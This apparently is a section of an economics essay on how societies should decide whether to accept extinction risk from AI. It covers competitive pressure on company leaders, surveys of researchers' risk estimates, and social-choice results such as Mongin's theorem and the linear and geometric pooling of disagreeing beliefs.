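### Going ahead without approving of the risk

Growiec and Prettner also mention that leaders may feel forced to gamble by commercial or geopolitical competition, an explanation that doesn't require unusual tastes. Suppose a chief executive has a γ of 2 and average consumption. If nobody builds the AI, his utility is 6. If only his rivals build it, everyone faces a 10% risk of extinction and his consumption doubles if all goes well, so his expected utility is 5.85. If his company joins in, the risk rises to 10.2% but his consumption triples if all goes well, so his expected utility is 5.99. He therefore joins, although he would rather that nobody built it. His risk cutoff for doubling consumption is still 7.7%, so his decision to join doesn't mean he approves of the 10% risk.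 If all his rivals reason the same way, they all take a gamble that each would have rejected if choosing for the world.

The argument does not depend on greed. An executive who gained no money might join because he thought his company was more careful and could cut the risk from 10% to 9%. He might be wrong, and his rivals may well believe the same about their own companies.

A policy change at Anthropic fits this account. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The company did not have to become more tolerant of catastrophe to make this change. If its rivals would carry on anyway, pausing alone would hurt it a great deal and might do little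 to lower the total risk.

The change is only weak evidence against Growiec and Prettner, though. In a close race no company has a significant lead, so the condition for a pause might never be met. A leader who was happy to take the risk could adopt the same policy and give the same reason.

A better test is whether a company would accept a limit, checked by inspectors, that also bound all its competitors. An executive who is going ahead only because of competition should welcome such a limit, since it would turn his 5.99 into 6. One who thinks the gamble is worth taking should oppose it, although he might also oppose it because he thinks the danger is small or does not trust the inspectors. If companies are going ahead because of competition, a more cautious chief executive would face the same pressure, and only an agreement between rivals could slow them down. If they are going ahead because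 of their leaders' own tolerance for risk, those leaders are unlikely to sign such an agreement voluntarily, and someone else would have to impose the limit.

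## What if people disagree about how likely catastrophe is?

Nearly every calculation so far assumes that people agree on the probability of catastrophe. But their beliefs about it differ at least as widely as their tolerances, so a society that wants to act on a single probability has to combine beliefs as well.

### How far apart are the estimates?

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It published the latest round in September 2026, although the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

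Other groups have given very different answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the Harvard audience mentioned earlier nearly the same question. The question in the table's summit survey was about extinction or disempowerment before 2100, and the one in the forecasting tournament was only about extinction.

| Group | Date | Answers | How they were selected |
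|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023; about one in ten replied |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Median 25%, mean 34%, range 5% to 95% | Attended a summit on existential risk; 59 agreed to share their answers |
| Harvard audience | March 2026 | Median 40–60% before the talk, 60–80% after | Chose to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
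| Experts and forecasters with strong records | 2022 | Middle 90% of answers between less than one in a million and 37% | Entered a tournament on existential risk |

None of these groups represents the public, or even everyone who knows a lot about AI. Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because they now publish less at the venues the survey drew its names from. People often become AI safety leaders because they already think the risk is high. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with current and former employees of AI companies, which have the same problem because the interviewers found people through their own contacts. One interviewee put the chance of extinction at about 50% and another at 10% or more.

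*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the chance of "doom", which range from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The people listed mean different things by "doom" and may also have different time periods in mind.

Many of these beliefs are also unstable. After a talk and discussion at Harvard lasting about an hour, 60% of the people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. The researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Their median date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

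Differences of this size can decide whether someone wants AI at all. In Jones's second model, a person with γ = 2 has a cutoff of 4.9% if AI brings only faster growth. That person would be almost indifferent between accepting and refusing AI if they held the median researcher's belief from 2023, but would clearly refuse it if they held the one from the newest survey.

### Saying yes for different reasons

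Suppose a society has two members. Ann would accept a risk of AI catastrophe of up to 35% and believes the risk is 33%. Ben would accept only 1.9% but believes the risk is 1%. Both would go ahead, so by the Pareto principle society should too. But if Ben came to share Ann's belief, he would refuse.

Suppose both have a utility of 1 in the status quo, so that successful AI is worth 1.538 to Ann and 1.019 to Ben. A utilitarian sum with equal weights gives a joint cutoff of 1 − 2/2.558, or 21.8%. If society averages their beliefs, it estimates the risk at 17% and goes ahead. If it gives Ann's belief more than about 65% of the weight, its estimate rises above 21.8% and it rejects AI, even though Ann and Ben both want it.

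Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls an agreement spurious if people reach it for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. One group of citizens wants the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The other group treasures that way of life, and wants the bridge because they expect too little traffic to threaten it. The two groups can't both get what they hope for.

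Ann and Ben's disagreement is milder, since both prefer successful AI to the status quo and the status quo to extinction. A race between two countries is more like the bridge example. Suppose each country has a utility of 6 if they agree not to race for advanced AI. If they race, the winner gets 9 and the loser gets 2. Each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, so each expects 7.6 and prefers to race. But only one can win, so their total utility is certain to fall from 12 to 11.

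### Mongin's theorem

In 1995 Mongin proved that this conflict is general. Suppose every person maximises expected utility using their own beliefs, and society does the same using a single set of beliefs. If people differ in both beliefs and tastes, society can't respect all their unanimous preferences without some form of dictatorship, in which its beliefs or its utilities are those of one member. Under the stronger Pareto principle, which also covers cases where some people are indifferent, no such society is possible, even with a dictator. The theorem needs some technical conditions to ensure that the disagreements are rich enough to matter.

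A simplified version of the argument needs only two comparisons. Suppose Ann puts the chance of a serious but survivable AI accident at 33%, and Ben puts it at 1%. One policy gives Ann an extra unit of utility if the accident happens, and another gives her 0.33 units whether or not it does. Ann is indifferent between them, and so is Ben, because neither affects him. Society must therefore be indifferent too. If society gives any weight to Ann's utility, it can be indifferent only if it also puts the chance of an accident at 33%.

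Ben then faces the same choice between one unit if the accident happens and 0.01 units for certain. By the same reasoning, society must put the chance of the accident at 1%. Society can't hold both beliefs, so it has to give either Ann's or Ben's utility no weight.

The problem arises because Ann and Ben differ in both their beliefs and their tastes. If they had the same beliefs, both comparisons would give the same number and society could use Harsanyi's weighted sum. If they had the same tastes, no policy could benefit one without benefiting the other, and society could average their beliefs without violating the Pareto principle.

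### Does such an agreement bind society?

Mongin would give up the Pareto principle. He argues that whoever decides for society needs a reason to prefer one option, and that the fact that people prefer it is not itself a reason. The reasons have to come from people's beliefs and values. When people agree on an option but their beliefs and values conflict, their agreement gives society no reason to choose it.

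Mongin extends this argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make life more convenient. One group welcomes the first effect and puts up with the second, and the other group does the reverse. He thinks their agreement still doesn't bind society. This seems too strong, because people who support the same political compromise almost always want different things from it. With the bridge, unlike in the race, everyone will get a result they prefer to the alternative.

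Ignoring unanimous preferences about risk can also be dangerous. If Ann's belief rose to 36% and Ben's to 2%, slightly above their cutoffs, both would refuse AI. The average belief would be 19%, below the joint cutoff of 21.8%, so a society that maximised expected utility at the average belief would impose a risk of extinction that every member rejects. This unanimity is just as spurious as the agreement to go ahead, but it is hard to see what would entitle a government to override it.

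A society could keep the Pareto principle by adding up each person's expected utility, calculated using that person's own belief. For Ann and Ben with their original beliefs, this gives 0.67 × 1.538 + 0.99 × 1.019 = 2.04, so society goes ahead. With the higher beliefs the sum is 1.98, so it refuses. But this society has no single belief about the risk. With the original beliefs, it acts as if the risk were 20.2%, a weighted average in which Ann's belief gets 60% of the weight only because she has more to gain from AI. It would also approve the race between the two countries, because it would count an expected utility of 15.2 when the true total can only be 11.

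Some economists, whom Mongin calls the ex post school, apply the Pareto principle only to final outcomes and let society use its own probabilities. Their approach rules out the race. Mongin objects that they don't say where society's probabilities should come from, and that most "final" outcomes are themselves uncertain. For example, a country that wins an AI race still doesn't know what the AI will do.

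### Weaker Pareto principles

Other economists have tried to limit the Pareto principle to agreements that deserve respect. Pivato and Tchouante describe an influential attempt by Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler (2004). Their version applies only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to the relevant events. If Ann and Ben both prefer one coin-toss lottery to another, society must too, but it no longer has to follow their agreement about AI. Even this limited principle implies that society must use a weighted sum of utilities and a weighted average of beliefs.

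Society's belief then lies between 1% and 33%. If Ann's and Ben's utilities get equal weight, society goes ahead when Ann's belief gets less than 65% of the weight. The weights on beliefs can differ from those on utilities. If Ben's utility counted twice as much as Ann's, the joint cutoff would fall to 16.1%, and society would refuse if it weighted their beliefs equally, for an average of 17%.

This repair also has a problem, because people can agree on a probability when each has only half of the relevant evidence. Mongin shows this with balls drawn from an urn, but it could also happen in a safety inspection. Suppose an AI system will cause a catastrophe only if it has two rare flaws, each with a 10% chance of being present. Ann checks for one and finds it, and Ben checks for the other and finds it. Each then puts the risk at 10%, so any average of their beliefs is 10%. But a planner who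 knows what each of them checked can work out that both flaws are present and that catastrophe is certain.

In 2014, Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed a different test, no-betting Pareto, under which society should follow a unanimous preference only if some single belief would lead everyone affected to have that preference. The race fails this test because each country would need at least a four in seven chance of winning to prefer it, and the two chances can't add up to more than one.

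Ann and Ben pass, because both would say yes at a risk of 1%. A unanimous yes to a single risk of extinction always passes, because everyone who says yes at their own estimate of the risk would also say yes at the most optimistic person's estimate, which is no higher. Likewise, a unanimous no always passes, because everyone would still say no at the most pessimistic person's estimate. So although the test is good at catching bets and races, it never overrides a unanimous answer about whether to accept a shared danger for a shared benefit.

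People may not have one exact probability in mind. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) lets each person consider a range of probabilities plausible. A person clearly prefers one policy to another only if it is better at every probability in their range. If society follows all such clear preferences, its range must lie inside the range of everyone whose utility it counts. In the paper's climate policy example, if the French government thinks the chance of severe warming is 10% to 50% and the British government thinks it is 40% to 60%, Europe should use 40% to 50%.

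Exact beliefs of 33% and 1% don't overlap, so this principle would make society ignore either Ann or Ben. Danan and colleagues therefore offer a weaker principle for choices in which everyone has the same tastes about the possible results. Suppose two designs for an AI system each lead to either success or extinction. Ann and Ben both want the safer design, so if both think the first is safer, society should choose it. Under the weaker principle, society can use any belief or range of beliefs between 1% and 33%. If it uses the whole range, it has no clear answer about whether to go ahead with AI, because going ahead is better at 1% and worse at 33%. A planner who judged by the worst case in that range would refuse to go ahead.

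Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, also want society to respect shared doubt. If nobody is confident that one policy is at least as good as another, society shouldn't be either. Applying this principle to every choice leads back to a kind of dictatorship in almost all cases, even if everyone considers the same range of probabilities plausible. In their example, two politicians both put the chance of an event at between 20% and 80%. Under a reform, one would gain 30 units if the event happens and lose 70 if it doesn't, while the other would lose 70 if it happens and gain 30 if it doesn't. Neither can rule out that the reform would be better for them than the status quo, even though it is certain to reduce their combined total by 40.

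Kurata and Nakamura avoid this by limiting their principle to choices without conflicts of taste. Society's range must then include every probability that all its members find plausible. Suppose Ann's range were 5% to 35% and Ben's were 1% to 10%. Society's range would have to include everything from 5% to 10%, and under the weaker principle of Danan and colleagues it could include nothing outside 1% to 35%. If society used only 5% to 10%, it would go ahead, because that whole range is below the joint cutoff of 21.8%. If it used 1% to 35%, it would have no clear answer, because the cutoff falls inside that range.

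Pivato and Tchouante use events whose probabilities are almost the same for everyone. Ann and Ben might disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but both would put the chance that its sixth decimal digit is a 7 at very nearly 10%. If society has to respect unanimous preferences only about prospects that depend on such events, it must still add up weighted utilities, but it doesn't have to hold any particular beliefs. Ann and Ben's joint cutoff therefore stays at 21.8%, but the result doesn't determine the actual risk. Pivato and Tchouante argue that there is no reason to expect one theorem to settle both how to weigh people's interests, which is an ethical problem, and how to estimate a risk, which is a problem of evidence.

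Separating beliefs from tastes seems right for AI, where new evidence may change beliefs much faster than tastes. But this approach could still override a unanimous refusal, so a society that adopted it might want to require consent before accepting a risk of extinction.

### Averaging 33% and 1%

Society still needs a single probability to use in its decision. Linear pooling takes the weighted average, which is 17% for Ann and Ben with equal weights. Geometric pooling raises each person's probability to the power of their weight, multiplies the results, and then rescales so that the probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to one. With the same equal weights, catastrophe gets √(0.33 × 0.01) = 0.057 and no catastrophe gets √(0.67 × 0.99) = 0.814, so the pooled risk is 0.057/0.872, or 6.6%.

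Geometric pooling has an advantage when new evidence arrives. Suppose a safety test produces a warning that is four times as likely if the system will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, Ann's estimate rises to 66% and Ben's to 3.9%. Society can pool their estimates before or after accounting for the warning.

| | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
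|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 17% | 6.6% |
| Weight on Ann's belief above which society refuses | 65% | 85% |
| Pool first, then apply the warning | 45% | 22% |
| Apply the warning first, then pool | 35% | 22% |
| Ann's 33% pooled with 0.01% instead of Ben's 1% | 16.5% | 0.7% |

With linear pooling, society's estimate can depend on whether people's estimates are combined before or after they learn the test result, so someone could change it by delaying the result. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that only one kind of method avoids this while keeping society's choices in line with expected utility and meeting a very weak Pareto condition. It combines utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically. The proof doesn't cover problems with only two possible states of the world.

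Geometric pooling can also combine what people know separately. In the example with two flaws, Ann rules out every case without the first flaw, and Ben rules out every case without the second. If society pools their beliefs about all four combinations geometrically, only the combination with both flaws remains, and the pooled risk is 100%. Linear pooling still gives 10%. Geometric pooling has this advantage only if society asks about the flaws, because pooling just the two risk estimates of 10% gives 10% under either method.

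With geometric pooling, however, one very confident person can dominate the result. Anyone who puts the risk at exactly zero brings society's estimate to zero, whatever the others think. Seven participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave an estimate of zero. This is a serious defect when the risk is extinction, and a planner who used geometric pooling would at least need to replace zeros with small positive numbers.

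### Whose beliefs should count for more?

The case for giving experts more weight is stronger for beliefs than for tastes. An AI researcher may know more than other people about how systems fail, but that is no reason to count the researcher's enjoyment of wealth or fear of death for more. If Ann is the expert and Ben isn't, society could give her belief 80% of the weight and still weigh their utilities equally. Linear pooling would then put the probability of catastrophe at 26.6%, and society would refuse, while geometric pooling would put it at 18.5%, and society would go ahead.

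It is hard to tell who has better evidence. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and forecasters who are accurate about the next year may not be accurate about the next century. Employees of AI companies see unreleased systems, but they also have money at stake. One interviewee in the series SMARTmania describes, who works at Google DeepMind, said people should be suspicious of her for this reason.

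Confidence is a poor substitute for evidence when deciding how much weight to give someone's estimate. In *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025), a planner who fears that people's beliefs are distorted gives more weight to those with narrower probability ranges. In one version of the model, the planner adopts one person's belief. For AI, this approach could favour someone who is sure that the risk is exactly 1% over someone who has studied the subject and can't narrow it down beyond 5% to 60%. At the Harvard event, confidence rose most among people who had known little about the subject beforehand.

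The right way to combine experts' estimates also depends on whether they rely on the same evidence. Suppose two experts start from a risk of 1%, and each then finds evidence that raises the estimate to 10%. If both read the same study, society's estimate should be 10%. If their findings are independent, the combined evidence raises the risk to 55%, but averaging their estimates would still give 10%. Nobody can tell these cases apart from a survey that records only final estimates, so experts should share their evidence before anyone pools their beliefs. Mongin mentions Robert Aumann's theorem that two people who start from the same probabilities can't go on disagreeing once their current estimates are common knowledge between them. If Ann and Ben still disagree after a full exchange, they probably started from different assumptions.

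### Why votes and payments mix belief with taste

A yes vote shows only that a person's estimate of the risk is below their cutoff. Ann and Ben cast the same vote, so the count doesn't show that one of them puts the chance of catastrophe at 33%.

The same can happen in a vote on how long to use AI. Suppose the voters are one person from each group in Example 1, and they believe the annual risk is 1.6% (γ = 1), 1.27% (γ = 2) and 1% (γ = 3). In Jones's first model, all three would like to stop after 2.4 years, so they would vote for this unanimously. If they then learned that the risk was 1%, their preferred stopping times would become 40, 4.5 and 2.4 years, and the majority would choose 4.5.

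A sum of willingness to pay multiplies each person's estimate of the annual risk by the value they place on a year of life. Someone who believes the risk is 2% and values a year of life at six years of consumption will demand the same compensation as someone who believes it is 1% and values a year at twelve. The total therefore doesn't show how much opposition to AI would disappear if people were better informed.

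It also gives more weight to the beliefs of the rich. At the start of Example 2, the total falls by $500 a year if a poor person's estimate of the annual risk rises from 1% to 2%, and by $24,000 a year if a rich person's does. A rich person's belief therefore counts 48 times as much as a poor person's, whatever either of them knows about AI. A vote gives everyone's belief the same formal weight, so an expert's estimate counts no more than a guess.

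A government could avoid both problems by asking people how much risk they would accept, as in the standard gamble, and estimating the actual risk separately. People could vote on the maximum acceptable risk, and a panel required to publish its evidence could estimate the actual risk.
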